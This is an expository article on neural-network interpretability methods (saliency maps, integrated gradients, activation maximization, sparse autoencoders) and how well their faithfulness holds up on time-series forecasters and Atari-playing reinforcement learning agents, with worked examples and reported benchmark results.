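# How well interpretability methods built for images transfer to reinforcement learning and time series

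## Three families of image methods, and what changes when inputs form a sequence

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer has many units, and each unit computes one number, called its activation, from the numbers in the previous layer. Training adjusts the weights in these computations until the outputs are right, but it doesn't produce a description of the rule the network has learned. Researchers have built indirect tools to recover some of that rule. They developed most of the older tools on image classifiers, which assign a single picture to a class such as "Siberian husky".

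Those tools fall into three families. Attribution assigns each part of an input a share of an output, and a saliency map displays those shares over the input. Activation maximization searches for an input that drives a chosen unit or output as high as possible. Decomposition splits a network's internal activations into parts that a person may be able to name. Researchers now use all three beyond image classifiers, on forecasting models, game-playing agents, robot controllers, and networks that score behaviour.

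### Attribution

The simplest attribution is a gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the slopes of that function are the derivatives of the class score $S_c$. The saliency of pixel $i$ is the size of its slope:

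$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_i}\right|_{I = I_0}$$

A pixel gets a high importance value if a tiny change to it would change the class score a lot. One backward pass through the network computes these values for every pixel.

Occlusion works with larger changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered portions of an image and watched the classifier's output. If $x_{\setminus p}$ is the input with patch $p$ replaced by some neutral value, the patch scores

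$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus p})$$

This needs no access to the network's insides. It does need a decision about what "neutral" means: grey, black, a blurred copy.

Integrated gradients sits between the two. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a baseline input $x'$ (for images, usually a black one), move in a straight line from it to the real input $x$, and add up the gradients along the way:

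$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i\big((1-t)\,x' + t\,x\big)\,dt, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for input $i$, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The scores sum exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

Two toy functions are enough to show how the methods differ. One, from Sundararajan and colleagues, is $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ if positive and 0 otherwise; it rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The other is a plain product, the running example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026).

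| Function and input | Gradient | Occlusion with 0 | Integrated gradients from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (½, ½) |

In the top row, the gradient gives the only input no credit because the function is flat at $x = 2$. In the bottom row, occlusion assigns a total credit of 2 for an output of 1, because removing either factor reduces the product to zero. Integrated gradients splits the credit evenly from that baseline, but from $(1, 0)$ it gives $(0, 1)$, because only $x_2$ changes along the path. Each answer is correct for a different comparison, so a saliency map means little to a reader who doesn't know which comparison was used.

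### Activation maximization

Attribution explains one output on one input. Activation maximization describes a unit in general, and the search has the form that Simonyan and colleagues gave it:

$$I^* = \arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda\lVert I\rVert_2^2$$

The penalty, with strength $\lambda$, keeps pixel values from growing without limit. The search starts from a blank or random picture and changes it while the weights stay fixed. Each step adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the update as $x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\partial f/\partial x$. The search finds a local peak, not necessarily the highest one.

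Without constraints, the optimization also tends to produce noise. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes high-frequency artifacts like those in adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. The usual remedy, from work by Olah and colleagues in 2017, is to rotate, rescale and crop the image between steps, so that only patterns that survive these changes remain. This relies on assumptions about natural photographs that may not hold for a table of sensor readings.

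Another approach is to search a dataset for the real inputs that activate a unit most, instead of synthesizing one. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) did this in *DORA* for the "Siberian husky" output of a classifier trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. The output activated most on pictures of several dogs pulling a sled, and also strongly on snowy backgrounds, so it may respond to snow as well as to huskies.

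### Decomposition

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) starts from a table $A$ of activations, with one row per position in an image, or per moment in a game, and one column per unit. It looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to the original:

$$A \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0,\; H \ge 0$$

Each row of $H$ is a part, meaning a pattern of units that fire together, and $W$ gives the amount of each part at each location. Because the matrices contain no negative numbers, parts can't cancel each other out, which tends to make them easier to interpret. The analyst chooses the number of parts beforehand.

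A sparse autoencoder (SAE) makes the opposite bet: very many parts, few of them active at once. The idea behind it is that networks represent more features than they have units, by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the method as an encoder followed by a decoder,

$$z = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}z + b^{\text{dec}}$$

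where training minimizes $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. SAEs became popular on language models, not images, and the dictionaries are large: for one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 features.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

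Reinforcement learning trains a network by reward instead of by labelled examples. At each step an agent meets a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and lands in a new state $s'$; the triple $(s, a, s')$ is a transition. Each transition earns a reward $r$, a single number. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that maps what it observes to its action. A discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so that with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 1 three steps ahead is worth 0.729 now. Three further quantities follow:

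$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big], \quad Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s, a_0 = a\Big], \quad A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The state value $V$ is the reward an agent expects from its current state onward. The action value $Q$ is the reward it expects if it takes a given action first, and the advantage $A$ is the difference, $Q - V$. If an agent chooses left or right by coin flip in a state worth 10, and left is worth 10.2 and right 9.8, the advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. Nearly all of each action value comes from the state itself.

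When nobody can write the reward as a formula, engineers train a reward model, a network that predicts the reward a transition or an answer should receive. The reward model needs interpreting as much as the policy does.

### Faithfulness and how to test it

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes, whether or not it looks plausible to people. If a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow, a heat map that outlines the dog is plausible but unfaithful. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to locate objects in a 2013 contest and reached a 46.4% error rate without training on location labels, compared with 29.9% for the fully supervised winner. This result is useful for judging how well the maps locate objects, but it is weak evidence about what the classifier relied on.

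Researchers have four main ways to check an explanation. One is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and compute the explanation again. If the explanation barely changes, it depends little on what the network learned.

Deletion and insertion curves test a method's ranking of input parts. The tester removes the highest-scoring parts first and measures how fast the network's output falls, or adds them first to a blank input and measures how fast it rises. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the output may fall simply because the damaged image is off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the network's training data. Retraining the network on damaged data removes that confusion but requires a new training run for every measurement.

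Sarpong and Commey describe a third check for text classifiers, in which researchers insert known shortcut words into the training data, confirm that the model uses them, and see whether the attribution ranks them near the top. The last check changes the environment that generates the input. In a video game, researchers can move the ball inside the simulator and have the game draw a new frame, whereas occlusion would cover part of the old frame with grey. The new frame is usually one the agent could have met in play. This check also tests a causal claim, which Sarpong and Commey separate from attribution because most attribution methods measure association unless further assumptions hold.

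### How well the methods did on images

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned the random-weights idea into a standard test. They tested saliency maps on the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 and on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They re-initialized Inception's weights block by block in 17 stages, starting from the output end, and compared the map from each stage with the original. In a separate experiment, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the training set, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

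Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which draws a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, as did its combination with GradCAM. Guided BackProp's maps did not change, however much of the network was random. The failing maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no model.

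With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks had been randomized, and rank correlations of absolute values stayed high. When signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline stayed visible because the input is a factor in the attribution. For a linear model with weights $w$, the attribution is $(x - x')\odot w$, the input minus a baseline $x'$, multiplied element by element by the weights, so random weights produce a noisy copy of the picture.

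Later work undermines the use of the randomization test to rank methods, though the test can still reveal failures. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that pure noise scores very well on the test, because two unrelated noise maps are as dissimilar as the usual measure requires. They also pointed out that randomizing the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, so any part of the input that had no effect on the lower layers before still has none. In their own occlusion test, Guided BackProp clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients, reversing the earlier ranking. But intact lower layers cannot explain why Guided BackProp's maps stay stable when every layer is randomized, so that failure still counts against it.

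*Playing the network backward* (2026) still runs the randomization test but drops the similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticized. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test as a complementary diagnostic. Results also vary by domain. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) tested integrated gradients on a weather-forecasting network, using five sets of random weights, and found that the method did fairly well for a hurricane forecast and 100 other predictions.

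*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), which studies networks that plan delivery routes one stop at a time, is the closest of these studies to sequential decisions. Disturbing the most salient stop changed the next choice in roughly half of all steps. Three attribution methods scored almost identically on this deletion measure but highlighted different kinds of features, so a good score did not show which explanation was right. The random-weights check showed, as the deletion score had not, that some of one network's saliency came from its architecture rather than from training. The trained network changed its choice only about 1.7 times as often as a random one with the same architecture, compared with 3.5 times or more for the other architectures.

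### Synthesized images and learned features under the same scrutiny

Activation maximization went longer without a comparable check. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) first showed that someone with access to a network can make its synthesized images show anything. They added a small circuit that detects whether the input is a natural photograph or an image being synthesized, and routes the two differently. Every output unit of Inception-V1 then produced a misleading image, while accuracy on real photographs fell from 69.1% to 68.7%.

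Few networks contain such a circuit on purpose, so an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues on an unmodified network is more worrying. If a synthesized "cat" explains how the network handles cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the intermediate layers as real cat photographs do. They measured this similarity layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthesized images scored near 0 through the first two thirds of the network. They converged with the real photographs only towards the end, which is expected because the search had optimized them to produce the same output.

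A mathematical result supports this. Suppose we know a unit's highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them. If we guess the midpoint for every other input, the error is at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for general neural networks, no other use of that information can guarantee a smaller error. Better guarantees are possible only for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable. The theorem concerns worst cases, and a real trained unit may behave far better, but the synthesized image alone cannot establish that it does. Geirhos and colleagues advise using such images to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and showing them beside real examples. *Probing the Probes* makes this comparison, and its synthesized images agreed with the natural ones.

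Researchers dispute what the random-weights test shows about decompositions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights and got features whose automated interpretability scores were surprisingly close to those from trained models. *SAEBench* (2025) found a clearer gap on tasks with known labels, where SAEs from a trained model did much better on most measures. Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder rather than the model, freezing part of it at its random starting values or keeping it close to them. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's behaviour. The label-based tasks can apparently detect that a model has learned something, but they do not show that the SAE has found the features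 the model uses.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were common, but most were rare. Four types of SAE each reconstructed 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

### What changes with sequences and decisions

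These methods have known faults even on images, and sequential inputs add several complications. A fair comparison for a game agent or a reward model should take the faults on images into account.

When inputs form a sequence, an attribution has to identify both the relevant feature and the time at which it matters. Saliency maps often fail to do this on multivariate time series, where many measurements run in parallel. The decisive detail can also be much smaller than the husky that fills much of its photograph. The ball in an Atari game may cover only a handful of pixels and still determine whether the agent loses a life. Methods that minimize average reconstruction error can lose such a detail because it contributes little to the error, and the rare features that the SAEs missed suggest that this is a real risk.

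Outputs also become harder to interpret. In the coin-flip example above, a saliency map of the action value 10.2 would mostly show what makes the state good, and little about why left is better than right. Actions also change later inputs. A feature with a small effect on one steering command may determine where the car is ten seconds later, but a saliency map of a single frame cannot show this effect.

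Two reward models can have quite different saliency maps and still train the same behaviour, a difficulty that classifiers do not have. This is because adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to a reward, for any function $\Phi$ of the state, changes its values but not which policies are best.

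## Saliency maps on multivariate time series

A multivariate time series is a table with one row per measured variable and one column per time step. A hospital monitor, for example, records heart rate in one row and blood pressure in another. The table has the same form as a greyscale image, so saliency methods built for image classifiers run on it unchanged. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested whether saliency maps stay accurate on such data. Their study remains the most direct comparison of images with sequences.

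### A benchmark with planted signals

Ismail and colleagues built 70 artificial datasets so that they would know which values carried the signal. Each example is a table of 50 features by 50 time steps, or 2,500 cells. They filled the table with background values from one of seven random processes, such as Gaussian noise or a noisy sine wave. Then they picked a block of cells and added 1 to each for the positive class, or subtracted 1 for the negative class.

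The 70 datasets combine each of ten layouts with each of the seven processes. In "Middle Box", the block covers more than 35% of the cells and is always in the centre. In "Moving Box", its position varies between examples. "Rare Feature" and "Rare Time" have thin strips that cover less than 5% of the cells. In two other layouts, the classes differ only in the block's position.

They trained four kinds of network and reported results for those above 95% accuracy:

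- an LSTM, which reads one time step after another and carries a memory forward;
- an LSTM with an attention mechanism that looks back at earlier inputs;
- a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides filters along the time axis;
- a transformer.

The ten saliency methods included plain gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. They also included SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and several methods based on Shapley values, which average the effect of adding an input over many possible orderings of the inputs. For a random baseline, the researchers shuffled the scores of a randomly chosen method.

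They scored each map in two ways. The first compares it with the planted cells. If $R$ is the saliency of a cell, $H$ the set of cells the map marks as important and $P$ the set of planted cells, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{H \cap P} R}{\sum_{H} R}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{H \cap P} R}{\sum_{P} R}$$

Precision is the share of the highlighted saliency that falls on planted cells. Recall is the share of the planted cells' saliency that falls in the highlighted set. Both weight cells by saliency because the scores fall steeply with rank, so neighbours in the ranking can have very different values. Ismail and colleagues summarized the results at many cut-offs as the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). They also computed versions for time steps alone and features alone.

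The second way is a deletion test, which replaces the most salient cells with fresh draws from the background process and measures how fast accuracy falls. This is only possible with artificial data, where the process is known. The training data contained no half-erased blocks, but each replaced cell still has a plausible value.

### The right moment, and nearly every feature in it

Most methods found the right time steps but gave high scores to almost every feature within them, including features that held only noise. As a result, recall for features was very high and precision was very low. The type of network affected the scores more than the choice of saliency method did, and no method was clearly better than the others.

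The LSTMs did worst, since masking their most salient cells reduced accuracy only about as fast as masking cells in random order. Across the benchmark, the methods with the steepest falls in accuracy had the lowest precision and recall in most cases, so a steep fall did not guarantee a good map.

Low recall may not be a fault in the maps. A Middle Box example has more than 875 planted cells that all carry the same information, so a network can be accurate while using only some of them, and a faithful map should then have low recall. The same redundancy could partly explain the LSTM result, because removing one group of cells leaves many others to rely on. Low precision is harder to explain. A gradient map may be faithful when it marks a few noise features, since the network may be sensitive to them, but that would not easily account for maps that mark almost every feature in a time step.

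### The same table as an image

As a control, Ismail and colleagues gave the Middle Box tables to an ordinary convolutional network (CNN), which treats the whole table as one image. Its gradient maps highlighted the planted features within the informative time steps. The TCN's gradient maps highlighted the time steps but did not distinguish the planted features from the others.

This comparison changes both the network and the data format. A second comparison keeps the TCN and reshapes the data. A 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit can become a series of 784 steps with one feature, 392 steps with two features, or 28 steps with 28 features. The maps were readable for the single-feature series and hard to interpret for the other two. The methods therefore seem to fail when an input has a time axis and a feature axis that the network handles differently.

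Ismail and colleagues describe the failure as a conflation of the time and feature axes, but they leave the exact mathematical mechanism open. They also warn against treating time series as images to get better maps, because this often makes the model less accurate.

### Temporal Saliency Rescaling

Because the maps were fairly reliable about time, Ismail and colleagues proposed to score time and features separately. Their method, Temporal Saliency Rescaling (TSR), works on top of any existing saliency method $R$. It first sets all features at time $t$ to zero, recomputes the whole map, and adds up the changes:

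$$\Delta_t = \sum_{j,u}\left|R_{j,u}(X) - R_{j,u}(X_{\text{without } t})\right|$$

Here $j$ and $u$ run over all features and times. Time steps where $\Delta_t$ is below a threshold $\alpha$ get a score of zero. For the remaining time steps, the method masks one feature at a time and measures the change in the map in the same way. The final score of a cell is its time score multiplied by its feature score.

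Suppose a model takes three features over three time steps, with every input equal to 1, and computes $4x_{A,1} + 2x_{B,3}$, where $x_{A,1}$ is feature A at time 1 and $x_{B,3}$ is feature B at time 3. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives those two cells scores of 4 and 2. Blanking time 1 removes the 4 from the map, so $\Delta_1 = 4$. Likewise, $\Delta_2 = 0$ and $\Delta_3 = 2$. A threshold of 1 therefore excludes time 2.

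The second step is ambiguous in the paper. The wording of the algorithm says to mask feature $i$ at time $t$, which is a single cell. The formula beside it sets the entire row of feature $i$ to zero. The two versions give different maps:

| Feature | Original map (times 1, 2, 3) | TSR, masking the whole row | TSR, masking one cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 0, 0 | 16, 0, 8 | 16, 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 2 | 8, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 4 |
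| C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If the whole row is masked, A has a feature score of 4 at every retained time and B has a feature score of 2. The product is then 8 for both A at time 3 and B at time 1, neither of which the model uses, but only 4 for B at time 3, which the model does use.

The formula as printed thus gives each feature one score for all times. The finished map is a column of feature scores multiplied by a row of time scores, so it cannot show one measurement mattering early and a different one mattering late. If a patient's blood pressure is decisive on the first day and their lactate on the second, the map would highlight both measurements on both days.

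The printed formula is probably a mistake, and code that follows it literally will mask whole rows instead of single cells. The paper's count of how many maps the method must compute matches single-cell masking, and its supplement explicitly describes row masking as a variant that takes less computation. For a 50-by-50 table, single-cell masking needs up to 2,550 maps, or 300 if the threshold removes nine in ten time steps, while row masking needs 100.

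With plain gradients on the TCN, rescaling raised AUPR from 0.331 to 0.399 on Middle Box and from 0.225 to 0.335 on Moving Box. The best unscaled method in the same comparison, a Shapley-based one, scored 0.344 and 0.288. Precision still stayed below 0.4 on both datasets. Both datasets also plant a rectangle in each example, which a product of row and column scores can represent, so these results would not show how rescaling performs on patterns that such a product cannot represent.

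TSR's results also depend on the base saliency method, because TSR measures how masking changes saliency. In the small grid above, plain gradients are 4 and 2 for any input, so masking doesn't change them and every rescaled score would be zero. Ismail and colleagues found that TSR did not improve SmoothGrad, and suggest that SmoothGrad's added noise makes it a poor starting point.

Later researchers kept the idea behind TSR but objected to scoring single time points. *EXCODER* (2026) points out that this may hide dependencies within a stretch of the series. *WinTSR* (2024) adapts TSR to windows of time and applies it to forecasting models.

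### Effects that arrive late

*Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2021) had already used windows for models that make a new prediction at every step. An observation may affect a prediction several steps later. Removing that observation alone may also have little effect, because the next reading of the same measurement often contains nearly the same information.

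Their method, WinIT, therefore removes whole stretches and subtracts. Let $i_{a:b}$ be the change in the prediction at time $b$ when a feature is unknown from time $a$ through $b$. The importance of the single observation at $a$ is

$$I_{a,b} = i_{a:b} - i_{a+1:b}$$

If a spike at time 10 triggers an alarm at time 12, hiding the feature from 10 to 12 changes the prediction a lot, while hiding it from 11 to 12 changes it very little. WinIT uses the difference between these two changes to attribute the alarm to time 10, then averages such differences over a window of later predictions.

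Leung and colleagues tested saliency methods on artificial series with three features, in which a spike in the first feature changes the correct label. When the label changed immediately, an occlusion method that substitutes values from the training data had an AUPR of 0.944. When the label changed two steps later, its AUPR fell to 0.005, while WinIT scored 0.996. DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with a reference and was not designed for time series, scored 0.883 with the same delay. A general-purpose method can therefore work despite a delay, at least when there are few features and the cause is a single sharp event.

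"Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction" also tests how much the evaluation depends on the way it removes an observation. Networks predicted death from 28 features measured hourly over 48 hours in MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records. One strategy masked every later value of a feature once a map had flagged it, which favours methods that flag early time steps because more of the series is masked. Another stopped masking once the real value had changed by one standard deviation. WinIT ranked first under both strategies, but the order of gradient methods and older occlusion methods changed.

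### What to put in place of a masked value

Masking can push a time series off-distribution, as it can an image. Masking with zero inserts a value that is ordinary in some series and impossible in others. Replacing one heartbeat in an electrocardiogram (ECG) with a flat line creates a pattern that may be absent from the classifier's training data.

Integrated gradients has a related problem. With a zero baseline, its path passes through copies of the series scaled down to 10%, 20% and so on. In *TIMING*, Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) point out that many of these copies are off-distribution, and that shrinking all values together preserves the relations between earlier and later ones, so the path never includes a series in which those relations break. They instead leave random segments at their true values and shrink only the rest, though the scores then no longer add up exactly to the change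 in output. On their main measure for MIMIC-III, this change raised the result for integrated gradients from 0.342 to 0.366 when they replaced removed values with zeros. When they used averages instead, the result rose from 0.172 to 0.177, a gain smaller than the standard error.

Other proposals change the replacement. The simplest, in *CoLaX* (2026), fills the gap with a straight line to avoid artificial jumps at its edges. Dynamask (2021) blurs cells with something like a moving average and learns which ones it can blur without changing the prediction. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) found that learned masks of this kind give smoother scores over time, but warned that local blurring may miss long-range dependencies. Smoothness also makes a map look more plausible without making it more faithful.

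WinIT trains a second network to generate likely values for a feature from its past values. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a generator to rebuild the whole masked series and penalize it for departing from the distribution of real series. Using a generator adds a risk, because its errors can make the explanation wrong.

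Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, measured how much the choice matters. They divide a series into meaningful regions, such as the parts of a heartbeat, and fill an absent region with a plausible curve from a statistical model. They then scored each explanation by the rank correlation between the importance it assigns to a region and the change in the classifier's output when that region goes. They did this once with generated replacements and once with a fixed, unrealistic replacement:

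| Method and data | Generated replacement | Fixed replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GRAIL, synthetic series | 0.872 | −0.184 |
| Integrated gradients, synthetic series | −0.288 | 0.568 |
| GRAIL, ECG | 0.828 | 0.374 |
| Integrated gradients, ECG | 0.518 | 0.426 |

On the synthetic series, the ranking of the two methods reverses between the tests. Each method does well when the test removes information in the way the method assumes. The disagreement is much smaller on real heartbeats, where both methods score above zero on both tests. Generated replacements are better for studying how a model behaves on realistic inputs, but Menadjiev and colleagues found that their generator's uncertainty estimates were inaccurate, most of all on the data where its explanations scored best.

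### When tests of the same map disagree

A deletion test can also fail when the effects of the deleted readings cancel out. Suppose one reading raises a patient's predicted risk by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2. If a tester removes both at once, the prediction does not change, and a map that correctly ranked them first looks useless. Jang and colleagues instead remove readings one by one and add up the size of each change, which would give 0.4 here.

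The rankings on MIMIC-III changed sharply under this cumulative measure. Plain integrated gradients scored 0.342, Dynamask 0.052 and WinIT 0.020. Several newer methods had looked better on older tests partly because they select readings that push the prediction in the same direction. To show this, Jang and colleagues ranked the readings using integrated gradients with the signs kept. After they masked the top 10%, 85.5% of the model's predictions stayed the same, against 97.4% with signs ignored. The signed version therefore looked much more effective, but its cumulative score was lower, at 0.248.

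This does not make integrated gradients the best method for time series in general, because the cumulative test replaces isolated cells with zeros, which is close to the comparison that integrated gradients makes. Leung and colleagues instead masked long stretches, which suits WinIT. Jang and colleagues also note that a method could inflate its cumulative score by alternating positive and negative readings.

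A good deletion score also doesn't mean that a map has found the pattern that distinguishes the classes. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) compared deletion scores with how well the maps found that pattern. Each series had one variable and 150 time steps, with a level shift, pulse, sine wave or trend planted in random noise. In four datasets the pattern was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it was twice as long. They applied gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion to two types of convolutional network.

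The maps matched the planted location better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but they scored better on deletion for class 0 in six of the eight. Averaging over both classes would hide this conflict. For individual examples, the mean correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.291, depending on dataset and class.

There was only one variable here, so confusing time with features cannot be the cause. Baer and colleagues suggest that a network may use only a small part of the pattern. With level shifts, for example, the maps seemed to highlight mainly the moments when the level changed. A map that marks only those moments may be faithful and still score badly against the full planted window. The same reservation applies to Ismail and colleagues' precision and recall figures, and is a reason to give more weight to their image control, which used the same planted cells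 for both networks.

### Whether one score per cell can be enough

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) makes a more general objection. It argues that a global explanation, which describes a forecasting model over all its inputs, should show which inputs affect the forecast directly and which only appear to because they are correlated with others.

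Suppose two successive values in a series satisfy $x_2 = \delta x_1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. One model forecasts $\beta x_2$ and another forecasts $\beta x_2 + \gamma x_1$, so only the second uses $x_1$ directly. A score that measures how the average forecast given $x_1$ changes with $x_1$ is proportional to $|\beta\delta|$ for the first model and $|\beta\delta + \gamma|$ for the second. If $\gamma = -2\beta\delta$, the scores are equal, so no threshold on the score can separate the two models.

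The second example removes the noise, so $x_2 = \delta x_1$. A third model forecasts $\beta x_2 + \gamma(x_2 - \delta x_1)$. On every real input, the term in parentheses is zero, so this model gives the same forecast as the first. But its gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $-\gamma\delta$, and all four gradient methods in the paper's experiment attributed importance to $x_1$ because of it.

Whether crediting $x_1$ is an error depends on what an explanation should describe. The third model does use $x_1$, and the models would behave differently on an unusual input that broke the relation between the two values. The gradient is therefore informative for someone worried about off-distribution behaviour. The paper instead requires that models with identical behaviour on real data receive identical explanations.

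Its other requirement is that an input should score zero if it adds nothing once the other inputs are known. In the same example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ determine each other, so applying this rule literally gives both a score of zero, even though the forecast varies with them.

The experimental results are also more mixed than the paper's title suggests. WinIT wrongly gave $x_1$ no credit in the model that does use it. Dynamask got all three models right, but its score for the direct effect of $x_1$ in that model was only 0.01, which the paper counts as a false alarm for a different method. The proofs rule out scores that consider one input at a time and gradients that respond to impossible inputs, but not every map with one number per cell.

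As a replacement, the paper proposes a larger table with an entry for each combination of source variable, target variable and time lag. This would at least record which forecast an input affects. The paper does not yet give a method for filling in the table that meets its own two conditions.

### A sales forecaster

Evidence from a working forecaster is more encouraging. Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, trained one convolutional network on 174,685 series of daily grocery sales. The network uses 90 days of sales and promotions for a product in a store to forecast the next 16 days of sales.

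Kechyn ranked the input positions of 30 randomly chosen series by attributed importance. Masking positions in that order changed the forecast faster than masking them in random order, with an average gap of 0.217 between the curves. Revealing positions in that order, starting from a neutral input, also recovered the forecast faster, with an average gap of 0.271. Both results are unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 and p < 0.01). But the standard deviations between series, 0.24 and 0.44, were larger than the average gaps, so the ranking for any one series may be poor.

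Kechyn also found that adding up scores can mislead. For a product that is almost always on promotion, the positive and negative scores of single days can cancel, leaving promotions with a total near zero even though the model uses them. Kechyn instead reveals whole groups of inputs in a fixed order, such as the seasonal pattern, then the recent trend, then promotions, and records how the forecast changes each time. These changes add up exactly to the difference between the neutral forecast and the model's actual forecast, though a different order could change how much is attributed to each group.

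Beating random order is a weak test, but the LSTM maps in the 2020 benchmark did not clearly pass it. The sales model, however, had only two input channels, one of which was a yes-or-no promotion flag. The task was mostly to identify the right days, which saliency methods already did well in the benchmark. Identifying a few relevant measurements among fifty at a given time step is harder.

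## Testing what heat maps say about agents playing Breakout and Amidar

An agent that plays an Atari game from the screen receives a series of images, so saliency methods for image classifiers can be applied to each frame. Researchers have mostly used the heat maps to explain agents' strategies, such as aiming shots or watching for enemies. But a strategy unfolds over hundreds of frames, while a saliency map measures how an output responds to changes in a single frame, so the viewer has to infer how the map relates to the strategy.

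### Blurring the screen

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2018), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues made videos of such maps for agents with an actor and a critic. The actor gives each possible action a score, which determines how likely the agent is to take it. The critic estimates the state value. One network computes both from the current frame, shrunk to 80 by 80 grey pixels, and a memory of earlier frames.

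The method is occlusion with a blur. For a location $(i,j)$, it mixes the frame $I_t$ with a blurred copy $B_t$:

$$I'_t = I_t \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + B_t \odot M_{ij}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $M_{ij}$ is a soft spot centred on $(i,j)$ that fades out over several pixels. A grey square would add edges of its own, whereas blurring the ball in Pong mainly makes its position less certain. If $u$ is the list of action scores and $V$ the state value, and $u'$ and $V'$ are the same outputs after blurring, the saliency of the location is

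$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - u' \rVert^2 \quad\text{for the actor}, \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}(V - V')^2 \quad\text{for the critic}$$

Repeating the blur and scoring at every fifth pixel gives two maps per frame, one for each score. Because both scores are squared, they measure how strongly a region affects an output but not in which direction. The blur doesn't change the agent's memory of earlier frames.

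Greydanus and colleagues watched the videos for signs of strategy. In Space Invaders, the actor's map lit up on a particular alien before the agent shot at it, so they concluded that the agent aimed its shots. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can bounce behind it. The critic's map suddenly lit up at the tunnel site and stayed lit until the tunnel was finished. They called this a "tunneling mode".

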